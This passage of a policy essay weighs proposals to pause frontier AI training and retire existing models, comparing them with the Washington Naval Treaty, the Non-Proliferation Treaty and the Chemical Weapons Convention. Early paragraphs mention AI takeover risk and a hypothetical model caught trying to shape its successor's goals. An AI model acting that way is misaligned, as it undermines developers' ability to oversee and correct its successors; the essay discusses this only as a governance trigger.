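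Whether the United States could safely stop alone depends on how quickly China would catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates that a rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stopped advancing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, or thirteen to fourteen if it couldn't follow American work closely. It concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people think, but it studied delayed releases and limits on companies' resources, which are milder than a full stop.

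Larsen and Dean now propose a softer rule, under which audited companies could spend at most 15% of their computing capacity on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up a more durable arrangement, such as MIRI's agreement.

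The AI Futures Project's fourth option, a ceiling on the risk each company may create, comes closest to retirement. If a company caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals, the ceiling would give the company a reason to withdraw the model until better safeguards were in place. The company would be acting on evidence about that model rather than following a schedule that retires models on set dates.

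### Whether the hardwired pause could work

The plan depends on a small number of suppliers. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on one German company for the mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, counts only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips also need and concludes that states could halt production. A columnist in TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* thinks people slightly overstate ASML's position, since competitors could overtake it. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of machine but still needs foreign parts.

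States would also have to find the chips that already exist. Krueger, a co-author of the plan, reports that they could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them, and Fithian points to the records that companies keep for sales and taxes. The remaining 0.1% might still matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra, or about 500,000 chip-months. If the world had 20 million similar chips, 0.1% would be 20,000, and a cheat who gathered all of them would need

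500,000 ÷ 20,000 = 25 months

to train an equal of Astra. That is slow, and Astra would already exist. But if training needed only a third as much computation each year, as in the estimate that MIRI cites, the same chips could train a model on ten times Astra's scale in about nine months by the pause's fourth year. Progress would probably be slower than this during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The calculation does show why the authors make the length of the pause depend on training efficiency.

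Stopping production would also help with a problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines. If computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, a secret project could reach the frozen frontier faster each year, leaving the other side less time to respond. Under a hardwired pause, capacity for inference could grow while capacity for training shrank.

The hardware is a weaker part of the case. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites surveys that found most enforcement mechanisms for chips to be policy proposals, not buildable designs. This is a stronger objection to programmable chips that check for approval than to chips with a model wired in, which don't depend on a lock. Fithian concedes that the tools for verifying what older chips are doing are still in development, but he argues that they need to catch only very large violations, because training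 a frontier model on 100,000 chips is hard to disguise.

Approved models could also become more capable without further training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. Fast inference chips would make those extra attempts cheaper. Holliday says the chips would prevent AI systems from improving themselves by training new models, but that would not rule out improvement by other means.

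The main economic difficulty would come during the changeover to new chips. If factories stopped making ordinary chips before they could make enough of the new ones, customers would face a shortage. Chips were already scarce in May 2026, when CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reported that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The plan would keep older chips running under supervision until production caught up, and its authors expect continued inference to preserve most of the economic benefit. They respond in Mint to the complaint that the plan would slow AI by saying that this is its purpose. The plan would also let scientists use training-capable chips for declared, open research at internationally governed sites.

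The authors are less specific about who approves a model. They admit that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators limit their market power. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, had already warned against a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. Holliday's safety standards would presumably decide which models qualify, but a standard written by the United States and China might favor their own companies, and a law office in another country would have to use whatever those two governments had approved.

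If some existing models are dangerous, governments have to control inference as well as training, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out, so approval matters even more. An authority that approved such a model by mistake could stop programmable chips from running it by withdrawing its signature, provided the chips had to renew their permission regularly. If the weights were built into the chips, the authority would need a way to switch the chips off remotely or inspectors to collect them.

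## The Washington Naval Treaty and its retained battleships

Battleships are the best precedent for freezing a class of weapon while keeping the existing ones. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger and more expensive ships. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building at once, scrap many of the ships they had, and start no new ones for ten years. They, France and Italy signed a treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force on 17 August 1923.

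The prospect of saving money made the idea attractive, especially to Japan. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) put Japan's recent naval spending at nearly half of national revenue, compared with less than a tenth in the United States. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, also saw that the Americans would have to shrink the fleet that threatened Japan.

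### Named ships and tonnage limits

The treaty's main limits applied to capital ships, which then meant battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armor). The official text, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), names 70 that the five countries could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, finished or unfinished, with a few exceptions. Any later capital ship had to replace an old one and could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches.

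| Party | Ships on the list | Their tonnage | Limit once replacement is complete | Limit for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty's capital-ship limits are multiples of 35,000 tons, the largest size permitted for one ship. The 525,000-ton limit equals fifteen such ships, the 315,000-ton limit nine and the 175,000-ton limit five. The United States, Britain and Japan would therefore end with fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Hughes noted in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* that Kato had publicly asked for slightly more than 60 percent. Japan accepted the ratio along with a promise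 by all three powers not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands.

Scrapping took place in two steps. First the owner had to make the ship unfit for war by removing its guns, ammunition, aiming instruments and radio, along with either its side armor or its engines. Then the owner had to sink it, break it up, or convert it permanently into a target. For ships condemned at the start, the first step was due by February 1924, six months after the treaty took effect, and the second by February 1925, a year later. This schedule quickly took the ships out of use and later made them hard to bring back.

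The United States gave up the most new construction. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, counts 30 American ships for disposal in his report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*. Fifteen were unfinished, and the United States had already spent $332 million on them. Those numbers match Hughes's original offer. The first entry in the treaty's American table lists 28 ships, 13 of them unfinished, because a late bargain let the country keep two that were still being built.

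### One ship from listing to replacement

The battleship *Nevada*, which the US Navy commissioned in 1916, appears on the American list at 27,500 tons. Under the general rule, an owner could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and could lay the keel of the new one after 17 years:

1916 + 17 = 1933

1916 + 20 = 1936

The American replacement table has the same dates, with a new ship, "G", to be laid down in 1933 and completed in 1936. The United States was to scrap *Nevada* and its sister ship *Oklahoma* in 1936, so one ship of 35,000 tons would replace two with a combined 55,000. It could change the order of scrapping, provided it scrapped the number of ships set for each year.

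The navy would have had to start disarming *Nevada* on the day its replacement, G, was completed, finish within six months of that day, and scrap the ship completely within eighteen. If G was late, disarming still had to start by 1937, four years after G's keel was laid, so a government could not keep an old ship indefinitely by building its replacement slowly.

A signatory could keep an old ship by not building a replacement. The 20-year rule set the age at which a ship could be replaced, and building the replacement triggered the duty to scrap the old ship. No article required the United States to scrap *Nevada* simply because it had turned 20. This made little difference while the signatories expected to build again in 1931, but it mattered a great deal when they changed their minds.

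### The bargain over unfinished ships

Hughes had proposed that each of the three largest navies keep one ship of the newest type: Britain's *Hood*, the American *Maryland* and Japan's *Nagato*. Navies called such ships post-Jutland because their designers could learn from the 1916 battle of Jutland. Japan wanted to keep a second, *Mutsu*. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, says *Mutsu* had entered service a few weeks before the conference and that schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of it. Another history site, Navy General Board, counts it as still under construction when the conference opened.

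The parties also disagreed about whether unfinished ships counted as naval strength. In the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes says his government could not ignore the construction it had already done, which was "manifestly a part of her naval strength". Counting unfinished ships made the American fleet larger and Japan's share smaller, and each side preferred the definition of an existing ship that favored its own shipbuilding.

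After a deadlock on 30 November, Hughes, Kato and Britain's Arthur Balfour settled the matter between 12 and 14 December. Navy General Board traces the talks using American diplomatic records. Hughes said that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build. He wanted to finish two American ships. Balfour objected that Britain had no comparable ship, since designers had only altered *Hood* after Jutland. He asked for two ships of a very large new design called G3. Hughes would not accept anything above 35,000 tons, so Balfour agreed to scrap four older ships in return for two new ones of that size.

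Japan therefore kept *Mutsu* and scrapped the older *Settsu*, according to *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report on the agreement. The United States completed *Colorado* and *West Virginia* and gave up *Delaware* and *North Dakota*. Britain built *Nelson* and *Rodney* and gave up *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax* and *Centurion*. Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons in May 1922 that his government had "no alternative" if the ratios were to hold (Hansard, 1922). Because Japan insisted on keeping *Mutsu*, the three navies ended up with five more new battleships than Hughes had proposed.

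A cut-off date gives the owner of a nearly finished project a strong reason to ask for an exception, because paying only the remaining cost secures the project's whole value. Newspapers reported that *West Virginia* had cost $15 million when the shipyard launched it, a week after the conference opened, and that completing it would take another $10 million. Naval Gazing describes both American ships as over 90% complete, which looks too high for *West Virginia*. Hughes first named *Washington*, a sister ship, but later chose *West Virginia* because the government had spent more on it. The navy sank the unfinished *Washington* as a target in 1924.

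Owners can also gain from a cut-off by starting projects they don't intend to finish. Britain formally ordered four G3 ships a few weeks before the conference. According to Navy General Board, the Treasury did not intend to pay for them, and the government placed the orders purely to have something to bargain with. The motive is hard to prove, but the Americans did count all four ships, which existed mainly on paper, in the tonnage Britain was sacrificing.

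The rule about late replacements also applied to *Nelson* and *Rodney*. They were due in 1925 under the British table, but Britain laid their keels in December 1922 and didn't complete them until 1927. Without the four-year limit, Britain could have kept the four older ships in service until 1927. Instead, it sold three of them for scrap in late 1926 and kept *Centurion* as a target ship.

### Rebuilding, conversion and the move to cruisers

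The negotiators knew that an owner could get around a ban on new ships by rebuilding old ones. The treaty therefore let owners rebuild retained ships only to defend them against aircraft and submarines, and limited the added displacement to 3,000 tons per ship. Owners could fit a bulge, an outer compartment along the hull that absorbs the blast of a torpedo, or thicken the deck against bombs. The allowance was about 11% of *Nevada*'s listed tonnage. The treaty also barred changes to side armor and to the size, number or general type of mounting of the main guns, with exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship. The naval rule restricted both the amount and the purpose of rebuilding, whereas the MIRI draft's cap on post-training restricts only the amount of further work on an existing model.

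The parties could disagree about the purpose of a change to a ship. The treaty didn't mention how far a gun could tilt upward, although a higher angle gives it a longer range. In the 1920s, Britain objected to American plans to increase this angle on older battleships. The United States held that the change was lawful, and when the navy rebuilt *Nevada* between 1927 and 1930, it doubled the maximum angle from 15 to 30 degrees. The ship stayed within the limits on tonnage and gun size, but it could hit targets much farther away than when the parties listed it in 1922.

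The treaty also let each party build two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the normal carrier limit of 27,000. To build them, a party could convert capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but after an earthquake wrecked *Amagi* in 1923, it used the battleship hull *Kaga* instead.

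Converting hulls into carriers looked like a sensible economy in 1922, because carriers were experimental. The treaty classed all carriers existing or under construction on 12 November 1921 as experiments, which their owners could replace at any age. But carriers later became more important than battleships, and the conversions had preserved hulls for them. In December 1941, the converted carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* were among the six whose aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor and badly damaged the battleship *Nevada*.

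Cruisers, the next largest type of warship, were a bigger gap. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Salmond explains that Britain refused to limit the ships that hunt submarines after its proposal to abolish submarines failed. The British delegates said that nine or ten German submarines operating near British coasts at any one time had occupied about 3,000 vessels. The US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records that in 1929 Japan's ambassador recalled little discussion of cruisers at Washington.

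The treaty stopped the most expensive part of the naval race, but some of the money and effort moved to cruisers, the nearest type of ship whose total tonnage it didn't limit. Navies treated its 10,000-ton limit on each cruiser as a design target, and many new cruisers came close to it. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser limits, and the United States, Britain and Japan didn't limit their total cruiser tonnage until 1930.

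### From the longer building stop to the end of the treaty

The parties expected technology to change. Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference to consider whether "technical and scientific developments" called for amendments. The conference was due as soon as possible after August 1931, when the treaty would have been in force for eight years. The powers held this review early, at the London Naval Conference of 1930, where they also dealt with cruisers and other ships.

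The London treaty extended the building stop. Article 1, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, barred the parties from laying keels for replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, although France and Italy could still build the ships that the Washington schedule had allowed them to start in 1927 and 1929. That schedule would have let the United States and Britain start ten ships each in those six years, and Japan six, so the extension postponed 26 new battleships.

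The London treaty also put off retirements. Under the original tables, the three powers would have replaced 22 old ships by the end of 1936. The London treaty named nine of these for earlier disposal, but because it prolonged the restraint on building, the other 13, including *Nevada*, could stay in service past their scheduled replacement dates. *Nevada* outlived the treaty by more than a decade. The navy repaired it after Pearl Harbor, used it to bombard the Normandy coast in 1944, and sank it in 1948 after using it as a target in atomic tests.

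The London treaty also showed that partial retirement can be reversed. It let Japan keep one of the nine ships, *Hiei*, for training if Japan removed some of the guns, armor and boilers. As the treaties expired, Japan began rebuilding *Hiei* as a battleship, and it rejoined the fleet in 1940. Sinking or breaking up the ship would have prevented this.

The Washington treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936 and continue after that until any one of its five parties ended it for all of them by giving two years' notice. By the early 1930s, many Japanese naval officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and the government wanted equality with Britain and the United States. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest date. It walked out of the last London conference in January 1936, and the United States, Britain and France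 signed a weaker treaty that March.

The treaty's fixed end date gave the naval powers time to prepare. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. Japan had begun designing *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in 1934, and laid its keel in November 1937. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) warns that AI developers who expected limits to lapse could likewise use the time beforehand to prepare. The naval record supports this, although the treaty also gave the other powers two years' warning that Japan was leaving.

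### What historians think the treaty achieved

In his *Foreword* to a collection of essays on the conference, the historian Ernest May recalls that through the 1920s people cited the treaty as proof that bold risk-taking could advance disarmament. After Pearl Harbor, critics more often saw it as a warning about agreements with a future enemy.

Some historians have criticized the treaty. Correlli Barnett, in *The Collapse of British Power* (1972), blamed it for weakening Britain's sea power and shipbuilding industry. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), argued that the limits restrained the democracies more than they restrained Japan. Emily Goldman was more favorable in *Sunken Treaties* (1994). She credited the success of 1922 to the political settlement in the Pacific that accompanied the naval limits, and thought later conferences failed partly because they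 concentrated on ships and neglected the political disputes.

Historians disagree mostly about what would have happened without the treaty. If Congress and the British Treasury would have refused to pay for the planned fleets, the United States and Britain gave up few ships under the treaty and held Japan to a ratio it might otherwise have exceeded. If they would have paid, the treaty kept both countries from using their greater wealth to move further ahead of Japan. Barnett's complaint about lost shipyards is stronger than a complaint about lost ships, because in 1936 Britain could vote money for battleships much faster than it could train people to build them. But the Depression would have closed many of those yards anyway.

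The treaty's halt on battleship building held well. After *West Virginia* in 1923, the US Navy commissioned no new battleship until 1941. The retirements achieved less, because many of the finished ships that were scrapped were already out of date. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* counts 28 American, 30 British and 13 Japanese ships of obsolete types among those the treaties removed. The 15 finished American ships initially chosen for scrapping were between 13 and 20 years old. The treaty mattered mainly because it stopped new ships, including the 13 that American yards had already begun.

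In July 1922 Salmond pointed out another problem, that the treaty restricted battleships but left aircraft, potentially their most formidable enemy, free to develop. By 1941 the retained battleships were much less important than the parties had assumed when they argued over *Mutsu*. This makes the treaty look better at saving money but worse at limiting naval power.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, countries had to scrap an old ship when its replacement was ready. The same rule would never retire an AI model under a training freeze, because nobody could build a replacement. The parties would have to set retirement dates that don't depend on one.

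## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its permanent exception

Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, except for five countries that already had them. The exception has no end date. Governments began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968, it came into force in March 1970, and it now has 190 members.

### The date in Article IX

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. China first tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff.

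The cutoff date passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to meet it. The rule also depends on a nuclear explosion, which other countries can usually detect, rather than a stockpile they can't easily count. The negotiators therefore avoided a quarrel like the one the naval powers had over whether the battleship *Mutsu* was finished.

A country that first tested a nuclear weapon after the treaty's cutoff date can join only if it gives up its weapons. According to a list from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, India abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968. It tested a device in 1974 and has never joined. South Africa secretly built a few bombs, dismantled them, and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear state.

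The exception applies to the five countries rather than to particular weapons. The Washington treaty named 70 ships, but the NPT doesn't list warheads or limit their number, so the five may replace old weapons and build more. Malaysia's delegate complained in 1995 that since 1970 the two largest arsenals had grown from 38,700 warheads to 40,000, and the other three from 400 to almost 1,200 (NPT Review and Extension Conference, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995). His comparison left out a peak of more than 60,000 in the 1980s, and the total was already falling when he spoke.

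In return for the exception, Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no date for disarmament and requires only negotiation, which a government can continue for decades without dismantling any weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that members must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but it didn't set a date either.

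### Two kinds of meeting

Article VIII provides for a review conference five years after the treaty came into force, and for further ones at five-year intervals if a majority of members ask. A review conference examines how well the treaty is working and can recommend steps, but it can't change the terms. Members adopt the conference's final document by consensus, so one country can block even a recommendation. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's governing board, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. A binding date for American disarmament would therefore require the United States both to vote for the amendment and to ratify it.

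Article X gave members a stronger power that they could use only once. Twenty-five years after the treaty came into force, a conference had to decide, by a majority of the members, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The superpowers had wanted unlimited duration from the start, but allies such as Italy and West Germany did not want to bind themselves forever.

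That decision covered the treaty as a whole, so members could not vote to keep the ban on new holders while ending the exception for the old ones. If the treaty had lapsed, the five would have kept their weapons, and everyone else would have been free to build some. The text also left open what would happen if no option won a majority.

### How the 1995 conference made the treaty permanent

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka presided, and 175 of the treaty's 178 members took part. The most detailed account is *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the talks.

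Most lawyers thought that if the treaty were extended for a single fixed period, it would end when that period did, and only Nigeria asked for this option in the opening debate. A series of periods was more popular, but its supporters disagreed about how one period should lead to the next. South Africa had argued at an earlier meeting that members should have to vote for each new period. Indonesia and ten other countries later proposed 25-year periods, each followed automatically by the next unless a majority objected.

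Of the 116 governments that spoke in the debate, 78 backed indefinite extension. Canada wrote a one-sentence resolution in favor and collected signatures, aiming for the 90 needed to prove a majority. It had more than 100 by the 5 May deadline, though some supporters held back until the last days because they wanted promises on disarmament first.

Supporters of a permanent extension could probably have won a vote, but they had reasons to avoid one. Members were still arguing about whether the ballot should be secret, and didn't settle the rules of procedure until 10 May. As many as a third of them might have opposed an extension without conditions, and opposition on that scale would have damaged a treaty that depends on voluntary restraint. The opponents were divided. Ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, which included most developing countries, met at Bandung in Indonesia in late April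 and tried to agree on extending the treaty for 25 years at a time, but a group of African states led by Benin refused.

South Africa proposed the compromise. On 19 April its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, surprised the conference by supporting indefinite extension in principle. He suggested adding a set of disarmament principles as a "yardstick" for members' conduct and making reviews more thorough. Dhanapala developed these ideas into a package in private talks with about 25 governments.

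The first decision in the package strengthened the reviews. Preparatory meetings in the years before each conference would deal with substance as well as procedure, and the conferences would "look forward as well as back". The second decision set out principles and objectives, calling for a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. Only the test ban had a date, because the nuclear-weapon states refused to accept a timetable for disarmament. The United States, Russia and Britain also sponsored a separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. It was meant to address the objections of Arab states to accepting permanent duties while Israel stayed outside the treaty.

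The conference decided that "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty would continue indefinitely. This wording allowed a government that disliked the result to let it pass and say afterward that it had only acknowledged the majority. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, call it a consensus that a majority existed. Shortly after noon on 11 May, Dhanapala put the three decisions to the conference and brought down his gavel when no one objected.

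In the speeches that followed, Malaysia's delegate denied that there was a consensus and said that a secret ballot would have gone differently. Canada's ambassador called the result "permanence with accountability", while Iran's called it a "conditional" extension, arguing that the other decisions were part of it. But the American negotiator, Thomas Graham, told reporters that the extension was legally binding and the other two decisions only politically binding, according to the Acronym Institute. If he was right, the five nuclear-weapon states received a permanent legal right in exchange for promises that no one could enforce.

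### Whether the other members gave up their leverage

Malaysia said that indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states "a carte blanche". Nigeria's delegate said it removed the urge to negotiate quickly, since after 11 May the five no longer needed anything from the other members. Early events gave the critics some support. The conference ended on 12 May without an agreed review of the previous five years, mainly because members disagreed about whether the five had done enough to disarm. China tested a weapon on 15 May, and France resumed testing in September. Governments did finish the test-ban treaty in 1996, as promised, but it still has not come into force.

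The critics' own proposal may not have achieved much. Under Indonesia's plan, members would have had their next chance to end the treaty in 2020, and with today's membership that would have taken 96 votes. Most members rely on the treaty to keep their neighbors from building bombs, so the five nuclear-weapon states would have had little reason to believe a threat to end it.

South Africa's earlier idea, to require a vote in favor before each new period, would have created a more serious threat but also raised the risk of losing the treaty by accident. The pandemic delayed the review conference due in spring 2020 until August 2022. If the treaty had needed a vote in 2020, it might have lapsed in the meantime or continued in legal doubt.

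Nzo argued in 1995 that a fixed term or a set of conditions could end the treaty, and asked what would happen if the conditions were not met. A country that gives up nuclear weapons depends on its rivals doing the same for as long as the danger lasts. As an end date approached, each country would want to be ready in case the others were preparing to build weapons, much as Japan designed *Yamato* while the naval limits still applied. Australia, Canada, Ireland and Sweden also thought a permanent treaty was the best way to get the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm, since those states would be unlikely to give up their weapons if other countries might soon be free to build them.

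This is a good argument for a permanent ban, but it doesn't explain why the exception should be permanent too. A treaty can ban new holders forever and still set a deadline for existing holders to give up their weapons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did in 1993. The five nuclear-weapon states would very likely have refused such terms in 1968. Even with the exception, France and China did not join until 1992. By 1995 the other members had no effective way to ask for a deadline, because Article X let them decide only how long the whole treaty would last.

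The states without nuclear weapons kept one form of pressure, the threat to leave the treaty. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, although the UN does not recognize it as legitimate, as Finke notes. Threatening to leave is a poor way to demand disarmament, because a country that did leave would look as if it wanted a bomb.

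### What the reviews have produced

Since 1995, two of the six review conferences have agreed on a final document.

| Review | Agreed document | What it contained, or what prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps toward disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Disputes over the agenda and over earlier promises |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament |
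| 2015 | No | The United States opposed a plan for a conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over a paragraph about Iran |

Gaillot (2026), in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, counts the final documents of the 2000 and 2010 review conferences among the treaty's successes. In the 2000 document, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without a date. The document also listed thirteen steps toward disarmament, one of which was to preserve the American-Russian treaty limiting missile defenses. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and the other members of the NPT could do nothing about it.

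The 2026 review conference opened in New York on 27 April and ended on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never submitted the eight-page draft for adoption because members didn't agree on it. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the main obstacle, a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused, and complained that the draft had dropped an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet then asked for agreement on better review procedures alone, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well.

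Commentators disagree about how much of the failure to blame on Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees the same pattern as in 2015 and 2022, when a single regional dispute blocked agreement, and thinks reviews should not focus on such disputes. Even without the Iran sentence, though, the document would have achieved little for disarmament. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the five had already had language removed that called on them to begin disarmament negotiations, along with even milder requests for transparency. The draft had also lost its call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their long-range weapons, which expired in February (Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*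 (2026)). Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, likewise thinks the quarrel over Iran drew attention away from the draft's weaknesses.

The treaty remains in force, and members are due to meet again in 2031. In late November, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, found that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

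The arsenals have nevertheless shrunk greatly. In 1995, Malaysia's delegate put the American and Russian total at 40,000 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 11,000 in those two countries in January 2025, out of 12,241 worldwide. Washington and Moscow made most of these cuts on their own or through treaties with each other, after the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for so many weapons. The reviews may have added some pressure, but they never obliged any country to retire a warhead, and some of the nine nuclear-armed countries are now adding to their stockpiles.

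### The fairness of a lawful class of holders

Critics have objected since 1968 that the treaty rewards countries for having tested early. It lets the five keep nuclear weapons because each exploded one before the cutoff date, but forbids them to any other member, even one with the same fears and skills. Article III requires inspections only in non-nuclear states, and each of the five can veto an amendment that would end its privilege. Even the delegate from China, one of the five, told the 1995 conference that the treaty was "unbalanced in certain aspects".

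The treaty's defenders have usually replied that the unequal duties were temporary and that Article VI would end them. That reply gets weaker each decade. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*, an analysis of the 2026 conference, argues that governments increasingly read the treaty's duties as separate, so that a nuclear-weapon state can enforce the ban on others while neglecting its own duties. Many non-nuclear states had already lost patience by 2017, when 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined it.

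A better defense of the treaty is that nobody in the 1960s could have made the five nuclear powers disarm, and a treaty that left them out would have put them under no duty at all. Non-nuclear states also get their neighbors' promise not to build bombs, which doesn't depend on the five. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nine countries have the weapons today. Some restraint would have happened anyway, because countries such as Japan and West Germany had American protection, but it's hard to believe the treaty made no difference.

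This defense justifies accepting the five as holders in 1968. It is a much weaker justification for keeping them on the list forever, because their neighbors' promises would be worth just as much if the exception had an end date. In 1995, several governments tried to limit the exception by declaring that the treaty's permanence did not extend to the weapons. Algeria's delegate said the main nuclear powers had themselves affirmed this, but they did so in speeches, and the treaty's text gives their exception the same unlimited duration as the ban.

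An agreement on AI could make the training freeze permanent but set an end date for the permission to run existing models. Other countries would have to get that date into the text before the owners' permission became permanent, because review meetings couldn't add it later without the owners' consent.

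## The Chemical Weapons Convention and destruction in stages

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997 and bans chemical weapons for all 193 of its members. Members that already had these weapons had to stop making them at once and destroy their stocks within ten years, so the convention comes closer than the naval or nuclear treaties to a freeze followed by retirement in stages. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

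### From declaration to destruction

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives a new member 30 days to declare its weapons. The declaration must include the coordinates and a diagram of every storage site, the total quantity of each chemical, the number of shells, bombs and containers, and the weight of chemical in each. The member must also submit a general plan for destroying the weapons.

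Inspectors then check the declaration against the stores. They count the weapons, seal the stores so that nobody can remove anything unnoticed during the count, and tag the shells they want to sample. From then on, the owner may move the weapons only to a destruction plant. It may carry out ordinary maintenance but may not replace the chemical or the shell body, or change a weapon's original characteristics. The naval powers had allowed greater changes to their ships, and the battleship *Nevada*'s guns could fire farther after it was rebuilt.

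The owner must give the inspectors at the destruction plant at least four hours' notice before each shipment leaves storage. The inspectors check what arrives, watch the destruction, and examine the end product and the mutilated metal parts. The convention defines destruction as an "essentially irreversible" process and bans burial, open-pit burning and dumping in water.

The timetable depends on the type of weapon. Category 1 covers weapons based on chemicals in the convention's Schedule 1, including the nerve agents sarin and VX and the blister agent mustard. Category 2 covers weapons based on other chemicals, and Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and specialized equipment. Owners had to begin destroying Categories 2 and 3 within a year and finish within five, in equal yearly amounts.

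Category 1 weapons had a longer schedule that started slowly. Counting from 1997, owners had to finish testing their first destruction plant within two years, then destroy 1% of the stock within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of it within ten. The 1% stage mainly showed that an owner had a working plant, and the schedule left more than half of the stock for the last three years.

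### Why the stages are percentages

Under the convention's verification annex, the order of destruction takes into account members' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period". The annex bases the order on a principle of "levelling out", which it doesn't define, though the arithmetic makes the idea fairly clear.

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. If each had destroyed 2,800 tonnes a year, the United States would have had nothing left after ten years and Russia would still have had 12,000 tonnes. With percentages, both reach zero on the same date. After the 45% stage they would have

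40,000 × 0.55 = 22,000 tonnes

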